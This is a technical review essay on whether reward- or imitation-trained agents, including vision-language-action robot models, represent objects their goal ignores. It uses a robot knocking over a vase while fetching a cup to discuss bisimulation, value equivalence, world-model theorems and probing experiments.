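# Does goal-directed training leave agents with poor representations of things their goal does not involve?

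## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A neural network that controls a robot turns camera images into movements through a series of layers. The pattern of activity in those layers, which later layers use to choose an action or predict future reward, is the network's representation of the scene. Training shapes that representation, usually by giving the network feedback on whether it reached a goal and little or none on anything else in the room. The network may therefore represent everything else poorly. This is hard to settle, partly because "the robot ignored the vase" can describe several quite different faults.

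In the running example, a robot is told to fetch a cup from a table that also holds a vase. The cup is the target, and the vase is a non-target object, meaning that the current goal neither names nor requires it. The robot grasps the cup but knocks over the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a similar example, in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and "will probably knock over the vase" in its path. The paper attributes this to the objective, since one that covers a single aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. This explanation leaves open what the network represents, because an indifferent robot could still represent the vase's position to the millimetre.

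### How the robot learns to fetch the cup

In reinforcement learning the robot tries actions and receives a number after each step, the reward: one, say, when the cup reaches the person who wanted it, and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the policy, the function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes, so as to raise the expected value of

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, usually just below one, makes later rewards count for less. Hitting the vase affects the sum only if it changes the reward, for instance by jamming the arm and delaying the cup. Many algorithms train an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which predicts future reward.

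In goal-conditioned training, a single policy receives the goal as an input along with the observation, so it can pursue the cup in one episode and a plate in the next. Much navigation research has this form. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang et al., 2018) sorts navigation goals into locations, objects of a given category, and areas such as a kitchen. It also recommends scoring each episode by $S\,\ell/\max(p,\ell)$, where $S$ is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. It lists contact with obstacles only as an optional extra measure, so an agent can score 1 while scraping along the furniture and lose points for taking a longer path to avoid it.

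Imitation trains a policy without reward. In behavioural cloning, people steer the robot through the task, usually by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,g)$ over the recorded data. This term is the log-probability that the policy $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the demonstrator's actions $a$ given the observation $o$ and the instruction $g$. In robot demonstrations, the instruction specifies the task goal (*LA4VLA*, 2026), so the resulting policy is goal-conditioned even though its training uses no reward.

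Engineers train most vision-language-action models (VLAs) by behavioural cloning, which *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls "the dominant paradigm" in VLA research. They start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and adapt it to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works from December 2022 to October 2026 and found that supervised fine-tuning is still the default way to adapt a VLA to a particular robot. Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts has become practical at scale only recently. "Goal-directed training" therefore has to include more than training with reward, or it would leave out most of these robots.

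Under imitation, the objective depends on the vase wherever the demonstrators moved differently because of it. If a person steers the arm around the vase, the data contain a detour, and a network that carries no information about the vase will predict that detour badly. Demonstrations on clear tables contain no such detours. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), two policies trained without obstacles each succeeded in 20 of 20 pick-and-place trials on a clear surface, yet such policies did not reliably avoid obstacles that appeared at deployment. We therefore need to examine the demonstrations to judge what imitation training encouraged a network to learn.

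### Irrelevant in what sense?

The wallpaper behind the table is a task-irrelevant feature in the strict sense, because its pattern changes neither the reward nor the best action. Nobody will ever want the robot to act on it, either. An agent could merge two rooms that differ only in wallpaper into one internal state and lose nothing. Discarding the wallpaper might even help, since new wallpaper would then not cause the policy to fail.

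The vase does not affect success either, but it matters to people. A reward for fetching cups does not distinguish it from the wallpaper, because the designer left out the human preferences that do. However, a heavy vase directly between the gripper and the cup changes the best action, because the arm has to go around it. The best action stays the same if the vase is thirty centimetres to the side, or if it is made of paper and topples without slowing the arm. Whether an object counts as task-irrelevant therefore depends on where it stood and how solid it was during training. A robot trained among vases that blocked its path had some reason to represent them, even if it was never penalised for breaking one.

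The plate that the robot must fetch next is irrelevant to fetching the cup but relevant to the robot's work as a whole. A policy that trains on many goals will need to locate plates in some episodes, so we should expect it to be capable of representing them. It is less clear whether it represents the plate *while fetching the cup*. If the simulator resets the table between episodes, breaking a plate during the cup task does not reduce later reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) changes this by adding a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In its simulated vase environment, the regular agent breaks the vase and the agents with the added reward avoid it. The added reward makes the vase more like the plate, in that it now matters for tasks beyond the current one.

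### Four explanations for a broken vase

If the robot breaks the vase, there are four possible explanations. The network may never have encoded the vase, so that no layer carried its position in a readable form at any stage of training. The network may have encoded the vase and then lost that information, either between layers, when early layers carry the position but the layer that feeds the movement does not, or during training, when fine-tuning erases something an earlier version of the network had encoded. The position may have been available right up to the output but had no effect on the arm. Or the network may have encoded the position and used it, but the robot went through the vase because that was the quickest way to the cup and the objective put no penalty on breaking it.

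Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguished accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from accidents that occur under a correct objective because of poor training data or an insufficiently expressive model. A missing penalty makes the objective wrong. The other three explanations look like failures of learning, but the same omission can cause them too, because an objective that omits the vase gives training no reason to preserve or use information about it.

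The clearest cases of a missing penalty come from small simulated worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, every agent that used the exact form of Q-learning (a method that learns the value of each action in each state) converged to the optimal policy for its reward. The regular agent broke the vase because doing so was optimal under its reward, and better perception would not have helped. In a subtler case, from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an algorithm infers what people care about from the state in which a person, Alice, has left a room. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot walked through the vase. Its description of the world had an entry for the vase, but the algorithm had given the "broken vase" feature a weight near zero.

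### What a probe can and cannot show

Large neural networks have no such labelled entries, so researchers look for the information with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers freeze a trained network $f$, feed it inputs $x$, and record the activity $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$. They then train a second, small model $g$, the probe, to predict a property $z$ from that activity alone. For the vase, they would run the robot's network on a few thousand table scenes, label each scene with the vase's position, fit $g$ on most of them, and test it on the rest.

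The probe has to be simple, and is often linear. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, explain why with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network might contain a floor plan of the living room. If the function from the network's activity to the floor plan is very complex, its existence reveals little about the network, because the function could be computing the floor plan itself. A powerful enough probe could find the vase in the raw camera image.

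Even a simple probe's score means little without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One comparison is with the untrained baseline, which is the same network before task training, with random weights, probed in the same way. Random layers scramble an image without destroying its information, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information from random features. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe places the vase correctly in 80% of scenes. If the untrained network gives 50%, training added information about the vase. If it gives 79%, the score mostly reflects what was already in the image, and if it gives 95%, training removed information. Li and colleagues include a similar comparison in their definition, under which a network has *learned* a model of the world only if no equally simple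 function could read that model straight from the input. A VLA has a second natural baseline, the vision-language model before robot training, which can be used to measure how much of the knowledge from the web survived.

*Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The property might still be represented in another layer or in a nonlinear form.

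A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Li and colleagues give the simplest example, a layer with two parts, where one part encodes the floor plan and later layers read only the other. A probe can then recover the floor plan even though it has no effect on the network's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on language models with a control dataset in which every training example has the same value of some linguistic property, so the property cannot help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from models trained on this dataset as from models trained on ordinary data. The paper suggests that pretrained word embeddings may supply information the task does not require. VLAs also start from pretrained networks, so the same caution applies to probing them.

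To establish use, one has to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does so by removing a property from the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Activation patching instead copies activity from one run into another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies it to three VLAs, using pairs of runs that differ in which object the instruction names or in where the objects stand, and measures the effect as

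$$E=\frac{d\cdot D}{\lVert D\rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the change that the copy makes to the arm's path, and $D$ the change that results from simply telling the robot to fetch the other object. $E$ is 0 if the copy did nothing in that direction and 1 if it moved the arm's path all the way. In one model, MolmoBot, patching a single one of the 36 connections between the vision-language part and the part that generates movements gave a value above 0.5. The analogous test for a vase would leave the cup where it is, copy in activity from a scene with the vase on the other side, and see whether the path bends.

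From here on, a network *encodes* a fact if a probe can recover it, and *uses* the fact if changing its encoding changes what the agent does.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Probe for the vase | Changing the vase information inside the network | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Fails at every layer and every stage of training | Finds nothing to change | Better sensors, or training that teaches about vases |
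| Encoded, then lost | Succeeds in an early layer or an earlier version, fails at the layer that feeds the movement | Affects the arm little or not at all by that last layer | Training that preserves the information |
| Encoded but not used | Succeeds at the layer that feeds the movement | Leaves the arm's path as it was | Training that ties the information to action |
| Not penalised | Succeeds at the layer that feeds the movement | Alters the arm's path | A cost for breaking the vase |

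Real cases rarely fill in a whole row. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a navigation VLA trained by behavioural cloning. Linear probes decoded approaching danger with about 74% accuracy at the layer that feeds the action output, yet the robot took no preventive action. The researchers concluded that the signal was "unused, not absent". They are probably right, but the evidence has two limits. First, the significance of the 74% depends on how many test frames were dangerous, since a probe that always answered "safe" would score the same if 74% of the frames were safe. Second, the researchers inferred that the signal was unused from the robot's behaviour, without intervening on the signal itself. The signal may well have gone unused because cloning did not penalise near misses.

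An agent can fail to use information about the object it is told to reach, as well as about a bystander like the vase. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept simulated scenes fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object in view. Across four models, the robot arm still moved toward the old object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and toward the newly named one in only 0.5–13.0%. Probes of two of the models recovered the new target's identity almost perfectly. The new instruction did shift the models' intermediate action predictions, but usually not enough to redirect the arm, so "use" is a matter of degree.

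Asking a model that produces language to name the obstacle is an incomplete test of what it represents. *VLAN* (2026) cross-tabulates such models' answers against the success of their movements. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct named the obstacle correctly and moved successfully in 4.5% of trajectories, and named it correctly but failed in 16.7%. It named the obstacle incorrectly but succeeded in 20.1%, and named it incorrectly and failed in 58.7%. It succeeded slightly more often after a wrong answer (about 26%) than after a right one (about 21%). *VLAN* cautions that a right answer followed by a failed movement does not show that action generation was at fault, because the model may have known what the obstacle was but not where it was.

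Non-use and a missing penalty are the hardest pair to tell apart from the robot's behavior, since in both cases the robot has information about the vase and still breaks it. It helps to arrange a scene in which the robot can't get the cup if it ignores the vase. If the robot steers around a heavy vase that blocks its reach but knocks over a light one that doesn't slow it down, it is using information about vases to control its arm, and it breaks the light one because it has no penalty for doing so.

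## What training objectives require an agent to keep

Reinforcement learning theory contains two families of results about what an agent has to represent. The first defines which differences between situations an agent can ignore without losing any reward. For example, a robot rewarded only for fetching a cup can often ignore the condition of the vase beside it. The second proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment, including the vase. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the agent's goals.

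### When an agent can merge two states

The first family rests on bisimulation, a rule for deciding when two states of the world are interchangeable. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. Sort all the states into groups. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

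$$R(s_i,a)=R(s_j,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_i,a)=P(G\mid s_j,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward and $P(G\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads into group $G$. The second condition concerns only which group comes next, so two states can lead to different members of a group and still count as equivalent. An agent that remembers only the group can predict future reward as well as one that remembers everything.

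To apply this to the vase, suppose the arm starts at rest and can reach for the cup either straight through the vase or around it. A straight reach arrives at the cup with probability 0.9 and a detour with probability 0.8. After a failure, the arm returns to rest and can try again. Lifting the cup earns a reward of 1. A straight reach breaks the vase, which is too light to slow the arm.

Now compare "at rest, vase intact" with "at rest, vase broken". Every action earns the same reward in both states, and a straight reach leads to the group "arm at the cup" with probability 0.9 in both. The reach does turn an intact vase into a broken one, but that is a move within a group if the agent merges intact and broken throughout. Both conditions hold, so the agent can merge the two. Small changes to the example forbid it:

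| Vase | Reward for a straight reach (intact / broken) | Chance of arriving at the cup (intact / broken) | Can the agent merge them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, no penalty | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | Yes |
| Light, penalty of 0.5 for breaking it | −0.5 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | No, the rewards differ |
| Heavy and in the way, no penalty | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.9 | No, the transitions differ |

A delayed penalty has the same effect. If someone inspects the room in the evening and deducts 0.5 for a broken vase, the two states earn different rewards at the inspection, and the second condition extends that difference to the earlier states that lead there.

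An agent that merges the two states anyway can lose very little. With a discount of 0.9, always reaching straight is worth 0.890 and always taking the detour is worth 0.878, which is why the robot without a penalty breaks the vase. With the penalty, the best policy goes around an intact vase and reaches straight once the vase is broken. A robot that cannot tell the two apart can take the detour every time, which loses 0.012 and only in episodes where the vase is already broken. The best policy therefore requires the distinction, but training puts little pressure on the robot to learn it. The pressure is greater if the vase is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, because no fixed detour is then safe.

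Strict bisimulation covers every action, including ones the robot would never choose. A heavy vase well off to the side still counts, because a wild sideways swing would hit it. Learning methods often use an on-policy version, which compares only the actions that the policy $\pi$ takes:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\lvert R(s_i,\pi(s_i))-R(s_j,\pi(s_j))\rvert+\gamma\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,\pi(s_i)),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j,\pi(s_j))\big)$$

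The term $W$ measures how far apart the next states lie, using the same distance $d$. This version merges far more, and sometimes too much. Suppose a heavy vase blocks the left half of the approach in one scene and the right half in another, and the policy passes on the free side each time with equal success. The distance between the scenes is zero, although the correct movements differ. A representation built only on this distance would hold everything a critic needs to predict reward, while an actor reading it could not choose a side. (Researchers have examined actor and critic representations separately, as the next section describes.)

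Which features matter depends on the goal as well as the state, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues define the equivalence over pairs of state and goal. A state with the vase intact and one with it broken can be equivalent when the goal is to fetch the cup, but not when the goal is to fetch the vase. They train two representations, one of the state and goal together and one of the state alone. The first can drop the vase whenever the goal is the cup, but the second has to serve every goal, and they prove that it suffices for any task whose reward depends only on the state. A robot policy may contain both kinds, with image layers that come before the instruction and later layers that combine the two, so a probe for the vase could succeed on the image layers and fail on the later ones even if training went as intended.

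### Methods that treat discarding as a merit

Much of this literature regards the loss of irrelevant detail as desirable. An agent that plans ahead needs a model, meaning a learned function that predicts the next state and reward, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size should spend its capacity on whatever affects planning. They compare models through the Bellman operator,

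$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big]$$

which takes a guess $v$ at the value of each state and updates it by looking one step ahead under policy $\pi$. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if they produce identical updates for all of them.

Fewer models qualify as those sets grow. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 140 of these remain free when a model must match the true updates for 2 suitably independent policies and 3 independent functions. With 10 independent functions instead of 3, none remain free, so only the true transition probabilities qualify.

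They also show why discarding information can help. When a class of models is too small to include the true one, the member that best predicts transitions may give wrong Bellman updates, even though another member gives the right ones. A small network trained to predict everything on the table could predict the vase correctly but have too little capacity left to do the same for the cup.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement so that a model need only give each policy its correct long-run value. The paper considers states that split into a part $x$, which determines value, and a part $y$, which does not affect it, such as the background of an image. A model can then assign any behaviour to $y$. If $y$ is the condition of a light vase, the model may predict that broken vases mend themselves, and the robot will still plan its way to the cup.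 The result depends on which policies the model has to evaluate. The value of a policy that reaches for the cup only after the vase breaks depends on the vase, so a model that must evaluate that policy correctly has to model the vase correctly too. Grimm and colleagues also show that the training loss of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, is an upper bound on a loss for proper value equivalence. The next section covers experiments on what MuZero's model contains.

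Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, build the preference for discarding into the representation itself. They first train a goal-conditioned policy, then define the distance between two states by how differently the policy acts when its goal is one or the other:

$$D_{\text{Act}}(s_1,s_2)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi(a\mid s,s_1)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid s,s_2))+D_{KL}(\pi(a\mid s,s_2)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid s,s_1))\big]$$

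$D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A second network then learns to map each state to a point so that the straight-line distance between two points matches $D_{\text{Act}}$ for those states. In tests that perturbed one part of the state at a time, the representation of a simulated four-legged robot changed a lot with the body's position and little with its joint angles. For an arm pushing a block, the representation changed with the block's position but little with the arm's movement.

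One of their experiments helps to separate missing knowledge from a missing incentive. A four-legged robot had to reach a target without crossing a dangerous region. The goal-conditioned policy, trained only to reach targets, went straight through the region and scored −760. A new policy, trained with a reward suited to this task and using the actionable representation as its input, solved the task with high success by iteration 100. At that point, the policy with the next best representation was reaching the goal only 5% of the time. The representation contained the robot's position from the start, but the original training had no reward that depended on the danger. The new policy also had to move the legs using a representation that suppresses joint angles, so the representation probably scales them down rather than erasing them completely.

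A more recent paper, *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025), describes a goal by how long it takes to get there from every other state. In a deterministic world, this is a list of shortest path lengths. The paper proves that this description is enough for an optimal policy and that it filters out "exogenous noise", which here means differences between images of the same underlying state. In the paper's example of robot control, the underlying state includes the poses of the arm and the objects. The proof therefore shows that the description can leave out the wallpaper, but it does not cover the vase.

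A dual representation clearly distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one. Suppose reaching and lifting take one step each and always succeed. The goal "cup lifted, vase intact" is two steps from the starting state with an intact vase and unreachable from the one with a broken vase, so its entries for those states are 2 and ∞. The goal "cup lifted, vase broken" has entries 2 and 2. Park and colleagues apply the encoding only to the goal, so the policy still receives the full current state.

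Whether goal-conditioned training makes the vase relevant thus depends on the form of the goal. A robot trained to match a photograph of the finished scene must leave the vase as the photograph shows it. A robot trained on the instruction "fetch the cup" can ignore the vase's final state, because fetching the cup satisfies the instruction either way.

### Freedom to discard and pressure to discard

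None of this proves that a trained network will discard information about the vase, because a network that stores everything satisfies the definitions of value equivalence and bisimulation just as well as one that stores the minimum. Grimm and colleagues note that the true model of the world is value equivalent for every choice of policies and functions. Similarly, a grouping that puts each state in its own group is still a bisimulation.

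Some methods train the agent to discard information. The loss that Ghosh and colleagues use pulls two states together whenever the policy treats them alike, and the bisimulation loss of Hansen-Estruch and colleagues does the same for equivalent pairs of state and goal. Ordinary training on reward or demonstrations has no such term, so information about the vase would have to be lost for some other reason, such as limited capacity or later layers overwriting what they do not use. Even layers with random weights pass on much of an image, so some information about the vase may well survive by default, even if the objective doesn't require it.

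The content of a representation also does not determine how well an agent performs. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced learned dual goal representations in simulated mazes with exact ones. Six of nine comparisons showed no detectable difference, and the other three did not all favour the exact version. On one large maze, they corrupted the distances until faraway goals ranked in reverse order. Success fell by 6.4 points with one algorithm and 5.1 with another, but neither drop was distinguishable from zero.

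By contrast, giving the first of those algorithms fixed sine and cosine functions of the agent's coordinates raised success on the same maze from 32% to 84%. The coordinates were already part of the input, so the change added no information but put existing information into a form the network could use more easily. This is a reason for caution when inferring what an agent does from what its objective requires.

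### Why a sufficiently general agent must have a model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the opposing result, that an agent capable enough across enough goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy, whatever its architecture or training. A basic goal in their proof is to reach some set of states or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can allow alternative sequences, as in "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

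The theorem assumes that the agent follows a deterministic policy and sees the full state of the world. It also assumes that the world has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is the failure rate.

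Write $P$ for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can pose goals to the agent and watch its choices can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\lvert \hat P-P\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a goal that works as a bet on how often a transition happens. Let the transition be "the vase tips over when the arm brushes past", and suppose for now that the robot can always stand the vase up again. If the agent moves left first, it succeeds if the vase tips at most $k$ times in $N$ passes. If it moves right first, it succeeds if the vase tips more than $k$ times. The agent cannot influence how often the vase tips, so its only decision is the first move, and a good agent picks the move more likely to succeed.

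The experimenter repeats the question for each $k$ from 0 to $N$ and notes where the agent switches. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are 10 passes, the chance of at most two tips is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" up to $k=2$ and on "at most $k$" from $k=3$. Dividing the switching point, 3, by the 10 passes gives 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can sometimes take the worse side, but only where that side is at least 0.9 times as likely as the better one. This makes the switching point less exact, and the bound above follows from a standard inequality on how far a random count strays from its mean. Each pass takes two subgoals and the opening move takes one, so $N$ passes correspond to a depth of $2N+1$.

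At depth 51 (25 passes) and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.105 for a transition with probability 0.5. The estimate then falls between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is a reasonable model of a coin flip. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.021, twice the probability itself, so an agent that treated the event as impossible would still satisfy the bound.

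If a vase tips once in a hundred passes, the chance of no tips in 25 passes is 0.78, so "at most $k$" is the right bet for every $k$. An agent that believed vases never tip would make the same bets, and they would all remain right until the true probability rose above about 2.7%. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the probability for a one-in-a-hundred event, the agent would need to be competent at goals about 22,000 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons need not learn low-probability transitions. Many accidents with bystander objects are low-probability transitions.

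Agents at the other extreme have only immediate goals, which must be met right after the first action. A second theorem shows that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. For example, a robot choosing between two grips should pick the first whether the grips succeed 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

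The experiments also included agents that broke the competence assumption. In a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theoretical bound gives no guarantee for them. The model recovered from the agents' choices was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts. The theorem's assumptions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least in a small world that the agent fully observes.

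The theorem concerns knowledge of how the world behaves, such as how easily a vase tips, and assumes that the agent sees where the vase is. It also relies on giving the agent goals about the vase to reveal what it knows. Since the policy is computed from the network's activity, the knowledge must be present in that activity when the goal is about the vase, but it need not be there while the robot is fetching the cup.

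### What the 2026 extensions add

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds when the agent chooses its actions partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin at every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The agent also needs to handle far fewer goals. For a deterministic agent, a choice between two simple sequences is enough, such as "the vase tips on each of $r$ passes" or "the vase stays up on each of $s$ passes".

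The extension to partial observability is odder than it sounds, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even in a world where the agent cannot see anything. The goals refer to the true state, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to satisfy them, and it may not notice when it does. Only the opening bet requires knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A robot with instructions about what its camera shows is closer to this second case, so it could perform just as well without knowing about a vase behind it.

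Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives results that fit imperfect agents better, since they require good performance only on average over a distribution of tests. One of them concerns memory. Suppose a robot has seen someone put a vase behind a box, or has seen someone take it away, and the camera now shows the same box either way. The test is whether something will fall if the arm sweeps behind the box, and the correct answers are 90% and 10%. An agent whose memory merges the two histories has to bet the same way in both and will be wrong in one of them. Nayebi proves that its average regret, the share of the best achievable success that it gives up, is at least

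$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the correct answers lie from 50% (0.4 in this example, and unrelated to the discount), and $q$ is how often the evaluation draws a merged pair together with a test that separates it. If this happens in one test in ten, an agent that merges the pair loses at least 4.4% of achievable success, so an agent with lower regret must remember the vase. At one in a thousand, the guaranteed loss is 0.04%, which would be hard to notice in any experiment. This result doesn't depend on repeated attempts, so it can also apply to a vase that breaks only once.

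Nayebi shows that simple bets, even when an agent always gets them right, may reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Recovering its size takes bets at several different odds. A robot that has learned "the vase will probably fall" might not distinguish a 60% risk from a 95% one. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must separate states that are "never tested by the goals".

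### Does real training meet the assumptions?

Bisimulation and value equivalence describe what an agent can ignore given a reward or a set of policies, while the theorems on general agents describe what it can no longer ignore as its goals multiply. What the agent must know therefore depends on how broad its goals are. A robot that only fetches cups can treat situations that differ only in their vases as the same, provided the vases neither block its way nor carry a penalty. If it must also move vases, avoid them, and say which of two routes is riskier for them, it has to know a good deal about vases.

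Current robot training covers a much narrower range of goals than the theorems assume. A depth of 51 means 51 subgoals in order, and the proofs rely on goals like "make this happen at most three times in ten tries", which people do not give household robots. General agents also do not perform equally well on all tasks, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) bounds the error separately for each transition, using only goals that involve that transition. For the robot, this would guarantee an accurate model of cups but not of vases.

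The instruction-following models that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly kept reaching for the old object after the instruction changed. They failed too often for the theorems to imply much about their knowledge, even though probes found the new target in two of them. The theorems only let us infer knowledge from competence, so an agent that performs poorly may know more than its choices reveal.

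Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but no sequence of arm movements restores a shattered vase. A simulator can restore it by resetting the table between episodes, but the agent cannot trigger that reset. Their original theorem therefore does not cover the irreversible accidents that matter most to people, and Nayebi's memory result covers them only if the evaluation tests the agent on them often enough.

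The closest match in practice is a policy trained to reach arbitrary complete states, including states that differ only in the vase. Even such a policy is usually given a single state to reach eventually, which is a goal of depth one. The first theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no useful bound at that depth, and their second covers only goals that must be met immediately after the first action. Neither theorem therefore establishes whether the policy represents the vase.

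## Controlled experiments on features a task does not need

If an objective leaves out the vase, a network can discard information about it, but training will not necessarily cause that. The most direct test is to build the inputs by hand, so that the researcher knows exactly which features matter to the task, and to probe the network before and after training. The cleanest of these experiments train networks on labelled answers. Fewer experiments use reward, and their results are harder to interpret.

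### Training on one property of an object

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each of a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, at a random position and angle. The three properties varied independently, so an object's shape, for example, did not help predict its colour. They trained standard image networks to name one of the properties, then fitted linear probes for all three to the upper layers of each trained network and its untrained baseline.

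Probes could already decode much about the images from the untrained networks. In AlexNet, one of the two designs, a probe decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still works on a map of the image). Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but both were above the 14.3% expected from guessing. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger, different letter. Probes of the untrained AlexNet identified both the small and the large letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing.

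Training raised the score for the property the network had to name, unless that score was already perfect. It lowered the scores for the unneeded properties below their untrained level, although they stayed above chance. The scores also fell from layer to layer, but this happened in the untrained AlexNet too. So if a probe finds less about a vase in the late layers of a robot's network than in the early ones, training may not be the cause.

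A network can name colours without forgetting shapes, so it is not obvious why training suppresses the properties a task does not need. Lack of room may be part of the reason, because the researchers had narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers to 29 units for these images. However, they did not narrow the hidden layers of ResNet-50, the other design, and it showed suppression too. Another possible cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight during training, so that only the connections the task keeps reinforcing stay strong. The experiment did not separate these possible causes.

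Training can weaken the representation of a useful feature if another feature is equally predictive. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour match perfectly, so that either gave the right answer, colour remained far easier to decode, and shape became harder to decode in some layers of AlexNet than it was before training. Colour was favoured over shape, and shape over texture, in the same order as how easily probes could decode them before training. If every heavy vase in a robot's training scenes were blue, the robot could learn to steer around blue things and end up with a poorer representation of vase shapes than it started with.

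A less reliable feature can even displace a more reliable one. To test this, Hermann and Lampinen replaced images with strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half held a hard one, an exclusive-or, which depends on how digits combine and which no linear layer can compute. When the hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time and the easy one matched it 80%, a five-layer network relied mainly on the easy one.

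Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But probes could read single digits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half that held a useless feature. The network had kept much of the information about individual digits, but not the feature that combined them. This matters for the vase because whether the arm is about to hit it depends on both where the vase is and where the arm is going. A probe might find the vase's position in a robot's network but no sign of the coming collision.

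### Distracting objects beside a target

A vase is a separate object, not a property of the cup, so the closest match among these experiments is the flanker task from psychology, which measures how well people ignore distractors next to a target. In one version, a brain-training game called Lost in Migration, a player sees several birds and presses an arrow key to show which way the central one points. Players tend to be slower and less accurate when the surrounding birds, or flankers, point in a different direction.

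In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024), Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues fitted a separate network to each of 75 players. Seven layers turned the picture into rates at which evidence built up for each of the four directions, and the model responded once the evidence for one direction reached a threshold. The researchers trained each network to reproduce its player's choices and response times, including the mistakes. Because the flankers influenced the player, they were relevant to the network's objective even though they were irrelevant to the game.

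Probes identified the target's direction with 27% accuracy in the first layer, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and with at least 97% accuracy by the fourth. Information about the flankers' direction and the arrangement of the birds rose and then fell. Information about the birds' position on the screen kept rising until the second-to-last layer and dropped slightly in the last. The networks thus extracted the distracting information before partly suppressing it, and flanker direction remained fairly easy to decode in late layers.

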